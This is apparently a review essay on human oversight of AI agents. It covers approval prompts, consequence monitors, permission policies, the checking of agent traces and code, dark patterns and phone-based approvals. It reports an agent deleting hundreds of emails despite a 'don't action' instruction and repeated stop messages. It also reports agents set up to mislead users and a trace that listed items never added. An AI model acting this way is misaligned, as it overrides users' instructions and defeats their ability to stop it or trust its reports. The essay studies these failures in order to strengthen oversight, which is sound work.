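If reviewers had kept a d′ of 1.26 and only become suspicious enough to refuse 14.2% of harmless proposals, they would have refused about 57% of harmful ones. By this estimate, greater suspicion accounts for about 12 of the 31 points by which the detection rate rose, and better discrimination accounts for the other 19.

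I would be misleading to treat that split as precise.

Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.52 gain in d′ between these two screens would run from about 0 to 1.1. For the 0.17 gain between the log and the consequence screen, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.69. The fuller screens clearly led people to refuse more harmful proposals, but how much their judgement improved is much less certain.

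Suspicion also had few drawbacks in this experiment, because half of the 240 proposals were harmful. If only 1 bill in 1,000 were fraudulent and reviewers kept the same two refusal rates, moving from the short description to the consequence screen would hold up about 190 more genuine bills for every extra fraud caught. The rates would probably change, though, since people become less willing to refuse when harm is rare.

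The consequence screen might still be worth the extra time. It took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs about $0.28 at the bookkeeper's $60 an hour. Because it raised detection by 31 points, the extra reading saves money if a fraudulent payment loses more than about $900, not counting the cost of delaying genuine bills.

### The four principles behind the consequence screen

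Hossain and colleagues designed the consequence screen around four principles, which they label D1 to D4:

- D1, restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- D2, bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the real tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of events and not from the agent's own description. If any of these change after the review, the system checks again.
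- D3, compose the consequence. One statement combines the proposed action with the earlier steps that matter.
- D4, keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the events that support it, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

The log screen already showed the restriction and the exact arguments, so comparing it with the consequence screen mainly tests D3 and D4. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, provides some separate support for D1. It found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, as well as whether the agent has permission to do it, and recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two.

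D4 is included partly because a confident summary in D3 could encourage the automation bias that the screen is meant to reduce. Every summary in the experiment was correct, so the results don't show what people would do with a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should show people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

Wrong summaries would happen in practice, because a program has to work out the consequence. Their monitor records what the agent does, and gives each new file the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it:

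ancestry of new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ … ∪ ancestry of input k

In the invoice job, report.csv therefore counts as derived from the raw rows. This is deliberately cautious, since an agent might read the rows but write only the totals to the file. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

In a separate test with no human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless cases. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 37.5% of cumulative violations instead of 86.2%, and its false alarms tripled. This further supports D1, because a general warning that an action is sensitive can't replace the user's own rule.

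The monitor flagged 89% of violations, while reviewers with the best screen refused 76% of harmful proposals. The cases were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but like Claude Code's classifier, they raise the question of why a person should be asked at all. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor should block clear violations and send "unknown" cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing.

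The consequence screen did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps, although it is meant to connect earlier steps. Reviewers approved these violations in 7 of 30 decisions with both the log and the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues think a single statement may be too compressed when the data has passed through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. However, 30 decisions per screen are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

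### The same description in three systems

What people do before they see a prompt may matter as much as the prompt's contents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

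One group answered a prompt for every action and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw prompts only for actions that an AI model had flagged, and approved 46.1%. A third group first set general rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that they were prompted about under their "ask" rules.

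Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although it looks like the cautious middle option. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with safety, though Yan notes that the study can't identify the reason.

Selection could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. People who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, so the most cautious answers are missing from the third group's rate. For a $25 airport lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people in the third group saw the prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group that answered every prompt.

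Overreach also isn't always harmful. In the group that answered every prompt, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Nobody's real money or data was at risk.

### Noticing that an agent is misleading

The people in these two experiments knew that their job was to approve or refuse, but someone using an agent to finish a task has less reason to look for trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks on a desktop or laptop computer, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Each person did three tasks with an agent set up to mislead its user. After each task, the researchers asked whether the person had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

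Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% also described the problem correctly. Describing it required some understanding of what went wrong, so the 2.7% excludes people who were only vaguely uneasy or made a lucky guess. Even 8.6% may overstate how many people noticed the problem during the task, because being asked about it afterwards encourages suspicion.

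These percentages probably refer to tasks, not people. Li and colleagues count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, which is hard to reconcile with 8.6% unless most people missed the problem in most of their tasks. The paper also gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 for each type of warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The low rates are believable, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

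About three-quarters of participants were confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more than the others did. An earlier study of a related problem, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), asked people to choose between their own reply to a message and an agent's reply that included sensitive information. It concluded that having users check the agent's final action doesn't adequately protect privacy.

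Li and colleagues compared the disclaimer with two stronger warnings. The share of people who noticed something was 8.6% with the disclaimer and 20.0% with a small reminder beside each of the agent's answers. It was 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until the person acknowledged it. The share who correctly described the problem rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert.

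The agent was misleading in every task, so the study didn't measure how often people would have suspected an honest one. Some people who noticed more may simply have become more suspicious, as in the four-screen experiment. Correct descriptions also rose, which suggests that greater suspicion doesn't fully explain the result.

The alert also appeared only when something was wrong, an advantage it would lose outside the laboratory. A real system would need a program to detect suspicious output, and that program would sometimes be wrong. People who had dismissed many false alerts might give the next one little thought.

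People who saw either of the stronger warnings but still missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterward. They took the warning as a sign of a well-made system, and one participant said it "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning that people see but don't act on may therefore make them less careful.

Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make checking easy. Interruption matters because people were absorbed in their tasks, and only 24% of those shown the disclaimer remembered noticing it. But an interruption helps little if checking then takes a long time. When checking was easy, as with the format of a letter or a search result, the alert raised noticing from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. When people had to check travel options or the authenticity of emails, noticing rose only to 15%. Each of these figures may rest on as few as 20 people,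 but the pattern fits the argument about the effort of verification.

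## Checking an agent's steps and its finished work

Besides answering prompts, people watch agents as they work and check the results at the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in real use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Three research groups have tested how well people monitor agents and check their results.

### The price of an aquarium pass

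*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's action trace includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

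In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In 10 of 12 attempts, the person and the agent ended up with a wrong answer.

The most common error was small and occurred in six attempts. The agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of the three then found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. Two people noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

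The 10 failures don't give a detection rate, because a person can notice a guess and still be unable to correct it. The question was also ambiguous because ticket prices changed from day to day. The three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation (the average price, the highest, or weekends only), and only the user can say which is right.

An agent's trace of its own work can also be wrong. Another of the three jobs was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

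Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed off. One noticed that the agent hadn't used the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
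- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made (for example, that the family would bring no guests).

Participants used each summary to judge two wrong answers and one correct one, with the full trace still available. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

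| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The specification did best, but it also took the longest. Each summary came with its own three questions, so the flowchart's may just have been harder. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

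On average, people ranked the original Magentic-UI screen last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the designs for checking an answer put it first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

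A summary of the process mostly shows what kind of step the agent took, but the error is often in how it carried out the step. For example, "Look up the youth price" is a sensible step even if the agent makes up the price. One participant described double-checking when the agent's path differed from their own. That habit catches bad plans but can miss mistakes in how the agent carries out a good plan.

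Reasonable steps are weak evidence if they accompany wrong answers almost as often as right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right, given that its steps look reasonable, is

(R × a) ÷ (R × a + W × b)

where R and W are the shares of all answers that are right and wrong, and a and b are how often the steps look reasonable in each case. As an invented example, suppose that half the agent's answers are right, and that the steps look reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. A reviewer would learn far more from a check that wrong answers usually fail, such as looking at the aquarium's own price list.

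Participants also found the mere presence of evidence reassuring. But the trace covers only the sources the agent used, so it may leave out a better source that the agent never opened. One participant complained about this limit of citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

Hiding the process has drawbacks. Some people felt lost with the specification, which gives the least detail about the agent's steps. They turned to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

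### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The final design combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with a version of the original screen. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

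Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Original screen | New design | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge, when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | Includes zero |
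| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new design seems to have made people faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed them. Both estimates are very uncertain, though the interval for the increase in confidence just excludes zero.

Accuracy rose slightly because people wrongly rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the original screen and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the detection rate stayed at 54%.

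Confidence also became a worse guide to mistakes. With the original screen, it averaged 5.0 when people rightly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one, so a firm could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new design, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. Each design had only 11 wrong acceptances, though, and a larger study might find that some of the gap remains.

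The green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. (By contrast, every statement was correct on the consequence-based approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested.) One participant said that a tick made the agent seem completely certain. Others often checked the parts with clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic can be correct even when the total is wrong because the agent invented the ticket prices.

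Because participants could use the web, many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Code that passes its tests

A passed software test can reassure a programmer much as a green tick does. The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a *silent defect*, a bug that the automatic tests didn't catch. In the other two, it had a *visible failure*, a bug that made the tests fail and that a comment pointed out. Participants had to get the code to pass the tests, but they knew that code that passed could still be wrong.

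They resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a programmer has to suspect a problem with refunds.

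The table sorts the 71 cases by how far the participant got.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the bug but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the bug but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the bug | 28 |

Participants produced evidence that would have exposed a silent defect in 35 of the 71 cases, and they usually understood it. The researchers' conclusion that participants never produced such evidence contradicts their own counts. The larger problem was that participants never checked for anything specific to the task in 29 of the 43 failures. Telling them to "check more" might not have helped, because nearly all of them were already doing some extra checking.

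More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An agent can give beginners code they couldn't have written, and they may be unable to judge it even if they check it more carefully.

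Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the gap overstates the difference in checking. They also spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded and 43% when they failed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

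People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough (out of 5) on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

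Researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check work more closely, and that a single success may be enough to end this. In their study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

This finding would matter to anyone who approves a long run of harmless actions, but the evidence for it is thin. The 11 cases came from six people, and if two more of those defects had been resolved, the rate would have risen to 27%. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The finding held after an adjustment for difficulty, but the main test gave a p-value of 0.046, barely under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

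The explanation also fits the pattern badly. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure gave them a temporary boost, their rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. A success after a failure may make people unusually relaxed, but chance seems at least as likely. The researchers call the result suggestive.

The evidence that feedback helped is somewhat better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before, but interpreted the results better. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

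In the visual-search experiments, by contrast, feedback made people more likely to miss rare targets. These results may be compatible, because feedback shows people how common errors are, and here two-thirds of the agent's solutions had a bug. A bookkeeper who got accurate feedback on a very reliable agent might well become less careful.

### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who supervised an agent while it worked. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates people into a choice they might not otherwise make. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched recordings of Operator that they could pause. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping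 it as disagreement.

The table gives the share of people who avoided the manipulation on six of the websites. Each percentage comes from roughly 11 people, so one person can change it by about 9 points.

| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the shopping cart | 70% | 100% |
| Box for sharing data already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded box about sharing data | 45% | 82% |
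| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25% | 50% |
| Data sharing buried in long terms | 20% | 33% |
| Pop-up that demands an account | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 websites, but in their detailed results, people did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two.

Some of this success was due to Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 of the 16 websites. If the recordings matched that test, a person could have done well on those 11 by letting the video play.

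On the other five websites (the last five in the table), Operator had stopped to ask the user. These stops are the closest thing in the study to approval prompts. On average, people working alone avoided the manipulation 33% of the time on these websites, and people supervising avoided it 54% of the time. So supervision probably helped, but supervisors still went along with the manipulation almost half the time on the websites where the agent was most likely to need supervision.

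Part of the benefit came from general caution. Participants often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping can prevent harm even if the person never notices the dark pattern. But every website contained a dark pattern, so the experiment can't show how often the same people would have stopped a harmless task.

### Divided attention on a split screen

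Participants watched Operator on a split screen, with the agent's written plan in one panel and the website in the other. Eight described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One wondered why it had bought a particular product and assumed the product was the cheapest. Working out the reasons for the agent's choices left them less attention for the website.

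People's attention also narrowed to what the agent was doing, which Tang and colleagues call *attentional tunneling*. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two looked only at the tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags but, after revisiting the website, thought the bags might be too small and would not have chosen them.

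After each task, participants said whether they had seen a deceptive design. They said no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. The difference is small, and tunneling isn't the only possible cause. If an agent avoids a deceptive design, its supervisor may have little reason to notice the design.

The evidence against the split screen comes mostly from interviews. Everyone who supervised Operator used the same layout, so the study can't show whether another would have worked better. Tang and colleagues recommend putting explanations and highlights directly on the webpage. That should reduce the switching, but highlighting what the agent looked at could make people even less likely to look elsewhere.

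### What people miss at each stage

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent pays a fraudulent invoice because it took the account number from a forged email. She might have caught the mistake in an approval prompt, while watching the agent, or when checking its work afterwards.

When an agent asks for approval to make a payment, the money hasn't been sent yet, so the person can still stop it. But the prompt may not show where the account number came from, and it is unlikely to list the older invoices that the agent didn't open.

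If she watches the agent, she can see it open the email, but she has only a few seconds to take it in, and her attention will tend to follow the agent to the next page instead of turning to last year's invoices. An approval prompt normally holds the payment until she answers, whereas an agent she is watching carries on even if she looks away. In Tang's experiment, too, doing nothing counted as approval.

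Afterwards, she has time to compare the account number with the older invoices, but she has little reason to, because the bill is marked as paid and the total is right. She would notice if the bank rejected the payment, just as the programmers noticed when a test failed. But a successful payment to the wrong person looks like any other successful payment, and by then she may be unable to get the money back.

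A review at the end therefore better suits work that she can undo. Several participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, correct it and let the agent continue from there. That would make an error found late fairly easy to fix in a spreadsheet, but after a bank transfer it would correct the firm's records without recovering the money.

Nobody has yet shown people the same errors at all three stages, so there is no good estimate of the stage at which people catch the most. The detection rates in these studies can't be compared to find out, because the tasks, agents and errors were all different. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, also points out that controlled experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. The Microsoft participants who judged finished answers were given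 one answer and told to decide whether it was right, whereas the bookkeeper has other work to do and must first decide whether to look at all.

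## Supervising an agent from a phone

Several companies now let people answer an agent's approval prompts on a phone when they are away from the computer where it is working. They can respond sooner this way, but they may see less before they decide. They may also have no reliable way to stop the agent, as a researcher at Meta discovered in February 2026.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. For weeks she used it on what she called a "toy inbox", where it suggested emails to archive or delete. She then asked it to do the same with her real inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

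The agent began deleting Yue's emails without asking her. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the chat, which shows the agent's commands and her messages. One command came with a note about a "Nuclear option" that would trash everything older than February 15 unless it was on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it didn't stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

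Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version. She said her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and that her instruction disappeared in the process.

This is plausible but unconfirmed. Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, and she said she might have missed one. The only evidence for the story is her posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that it wasn't real.

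She called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. If her explanation is right, she could not have discovered the danger in those weeks, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### Why the agent didn't ask

Yue's instruction was a sentence in a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model could still read it and followed it. An enforced approval prompt doesn't depend on the model's memory, because a separate program holds the command until a person answers.

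OpenClaw already had such a feature. An early copy of its guide, *Exec approvals*, describes a prompt that shows the command, its arguments and the folder it would run in. The user can forward these prompts to a chat app and answer them there. If nobody answers in time, the command doesn't run. Yue's settings, whatever they were, let the email commands run without a prompt.

After the deletions, the agent told her it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still text and works only if the model follows it.

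The instruction could have disappeared just as easily if Yue had typed it on the Mac mini, so the phone didn't cause this failure. The incident also doesn't show how carefully people review prompts on a phone, because she was never given a prompt to review.

### Why her messages didn't stop it

The phone mattered more once the deletions had started, because Yue could use it to see the commands and send text, but she could kill the processes only at the computer.

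Yue might have been able to stop the agent by sending "stop" on its own, which she never did. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X saying that this word makes OpenClaw abort whatever it's doing. OpenClaw (2026) soon added more stop phrases in version 2026.2.24, which Openclaw Newsletter had listed by February 25. The new phrases included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. The release notes don't mention her, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

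OpenClaw's *FAQ* now also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of her commands should work. But the phrase still has to be the entire message. "Stop, you're deleting my email" isn't on the list, so by default OpenClaw passes it to the model as guidance, which takes effect only when the model reaches its next step.

One reason to be strict about which messages stop the agent is that a user who writes "stop including newsletters in the summary" wants to change the job, not end it. OpenClaw also has a setting that aborts the current run whenever a new message arrives, which would have suited Yue but would annoy someone who often adds details. A labelled stop button would avoid the problem, since a frightened user wouldn't have to guess the right phrase.

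A different command is needed to stop programs that the agent has left running in the background, and OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to run it. That is a weak safeguard if the agent is no longer following instructions.

### Claude Code and Codex on a phone

With Claude Code's Remote Control, users can read the conversation and reply in the Claude app while the agent keeps working on their computer. OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT app on May 14, 2026, and the feature was generally available on all paid plans by July, according to Vaughan's *Codex Remote GA* (2026). GitHub's *About remote control* describes a similar feature for its Copilot agent.

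The table compares the first two, using Anthropic's *Remote Control* and the May version of OpenAI's *Remote connections*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | When Claude needs a decision, if the user has turned this on | When Codex needs attention |
| Text of the notification | Not documented | Not documented |
| What the user can read in the app | The conversation, plus changes to files if the project uses Git (a version-control system) | Terminal output, changes to files, test results and screenshots |
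| If nobody answers | The prompt stays open | Not documented |
| Stopping work remotely | The user can stop background tasks | The user can send new instructions, but no stop control is documented |

A notification may also arrive late or not at all. Anthropic warns that an iPhone's Focus mode can suppress it and that battery-saving settings on Android can delay it. Claude Code doesn't send one while the user is typing in the connected terminal.

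One Codex user, HanakoAbsed, complained on OpenAI's forum that approval requests were too easy to miss. The button could be small and low on the screen, HanakoAbsed wrote in *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, so people might think Codex was still working when it was waiting for them. HanakoAbsed asked OpenAI for notifications that name the action. These would let people judge whether a request was urgent, but could also make them feel they had read enough to approve it.

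If the user doesn't respond to a permission prompt in Claude Code, the action doesn't happen and the work is stuck. This gives her a reason to answer quickly, even if it's a bad time to read a command. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) gives examples that include approving a request while waiting for coffee and choosing between two approaches during a commute. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) warned that people multitasking on a small screen could make more errors, though it cited no study.

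If a browser loses contact with a Claude Code session, the user can't tell from the error message whether Claude is still working. Anthropic tells users to check on the computer itself, which someone who sees a mistake happening while on a train can't do.

People can also use the phone to change settings that affect later prompts. Anthropic lets them switch a Remote Control session to auto mode from the app, but not to bypass mode. The optional Trusted Devices feature requires a recent sign-in or a check such as Face ID before someone can control a session. This helps confirm who is answering a prompt, but not whether they have read it.

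### From the terminal to the lock screen

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy a folder of customer files, keeping the recent ones. It asks to run a Python script that includes these lines:

```python
for f in files:
    if is_old(f):
        back_up(f)
    delete(f)
```

The script backs up only the old files but then deletes every file. If its last line were indented one level further, it would delete only the old ones. A careful reader could catch this on a computer, but it is harder to catch on a phone, and harder still on the phone's lock screen.

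In the terminal, the developer can read the script with its indentation and open the folder in another window. She can also run her own command by starting a line with an exclamation mark.

In the Claude app, she can still follow the conversation, but she can no longer see her other windows or run her own commands. A line that starts with an exclamation mark goes to Claude as an ordinary message. She could ask Claude what is in the folder, but then she would be relying on the agent she is trying to check. The list of file changes won't help either, because the script hasn't run yet.

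**In a separate chat app**, such as Telegram, she may also lose the layout of the script. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes an experimental feature that relays approval prompts to such apps and turns each run of spaces or line breaks into a single space. The lines above would become:

```text
for f in files: if is_old(f): back_up(f) delete(f)
```

All the words are still there, but she can no longer tell which files the script would delete. If text is longer than 3,500 characters, Claude Code also cuts out the middle and shows how many characters are missing. It keeps the end, which may contain the harmful part of a long command. Versions before 2.1.211 cut the command's details to 200 characters.

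A lock-screen notification may show only that Claude is waiting. The user has no basis for a decision until she opens an app and reads the proposed script.

Other chat tools show less of a proposed action. Little Bear Apps' *Interactive approval* describes a Telegram tool that shows at most four removed and four added lines of an edit, the first eight lines of a new file, or 200 characters of a command. The tool shows how much it has left out, but the user would have to look elsewhere to see a harmful fifth added line.

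The tools also differ in how much a hasty answer can allow. To approve a relayed Claude Code prompt, the user types "yes" and a five-letter code. The code keeps her from approving the wrong request, although she can copy it without reading the command. Her answer covers only that action, unlike "don't ask again" in the terminal. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a faster method in the chat app Matrix, where people can answer with emoji reactions. A tick allows a command once and an infinity sign allows it always, so a single tap can remove later prompts for that command.

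These problems make a phone look worse than a computer, but people who approve actions on a phone often wouldn't otherwise review them carefully at a desk. Anthropic mentions bypass mode, which skips approval prompts, as an option for unattended work. A developer who would otherwise turn off the prompts before leaving the house might be safer reading them on a cramped phone screen.

### Evidence on phones and approvals

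None of the experiments on AI approvals described so far compared phones with computers. In Li and colleagues' study of misleading agents, for example, everyone used a desktop or laptop. These experiments can't show whether the same person would approve harmful proposals more often on a phone than on a computer.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a phone or a computer, show them the same mixture of harmful and harmless proposals, and measure the detection rate and the legitimate approval rate. If people caught 50% of harmful proposals on a computer and 40% on a phone, researchers would need about 385 decisions about harmful proposals on each device for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person saw six harmful proposals, that would take about 65 people per device, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

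That test still wouldn't explain the difference. People might do worse on phones because the screen is small, the prompt leaves things out, or they're walking down the street. To separate these causes, researchers could give one group the full prompt on a phone at a quiet desk, give a second group a shortened prompt in the same setting, and have a third group answer while doing something else.

Evidence from other fields covers parts of this. Reading experiments can show whether people understand the same text less well on a small screen, and trading records can show whether the same investor takes more risks on a phone. Studies of security warnings and sign-in requests can provide evidence about the effects of distraction and habit. The closest evidence on the effect of leaving out part of the command is still Hossain and colleagues' small experiment, which suggests that people approve fewer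 harmful proposals when they can see an action's exact arguments.

AI companies could also compare answers from phones and computers in their own records. But a higher approval rate on phones wouldn't show that people were less careful there, since they might approve the easy requests on the train and leave the hard ones until they got back to their desks.

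## Reading on phones, computers and paper

People who approve commands on a phone may understand less of what they read because the screen is small. Discussions of this often mix it up with whether people read worse on screens than on paper. Researchers have compared screens with paper for decades, mostly using computers, but they have compared small screens with large ones much less often. Screen size matters more to a developer who can either answer a prompt on her phone or wait until she's back at her computer. Even if people read worse on screens than on paper, they might read equally well on phones and computers.

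### Screens and paper

*Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies with 171,055 participants. People read similar texts on paper or on a screen and then took a comprehension test. The paper left out texts with links and other features that print can't reproduce.

Across the 38 studies in which different people read on paper and on screens, those who used screens understood slightly less on average (Hedges' g = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.14). The average effect was the same in the 16 studies in which the same people used both. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person reading on a screen did about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of those reading on paper.

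The gap varied a lot between studies. Delgado and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.14, so in some settings people probably read just as well on a screen. The table shows how the gap changed with reading conditions in the studies with separate groups.

| Conditions compared | Screen against paper (g) | Significant difference between the conditions? |
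|---|---|---|
| Time limit / reader's own pace | −0.26 / −0.09 | Yes |
| Informational text / stories | −0.27 / 0.01 | Yes |
| Computer / handheld device | −0.23 / −0.12 | No |
| Scrolling / no scrolling | −0.25 / −0.13 | No |

The type of text explained 31% of the variation between studies. People understood informational texts less well on screens, and an approval prompt is informational. Time limits, which seem especially relevant to approvals because people often answer prompts in a hurry, explained only 5% of the variation (p = 0.04).

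Practice with screens doesn't seem to have reduced the advantage of paper, which grew by about 0.01 a year between 2000 and 2017 even though people were increasingly using computers and phones.

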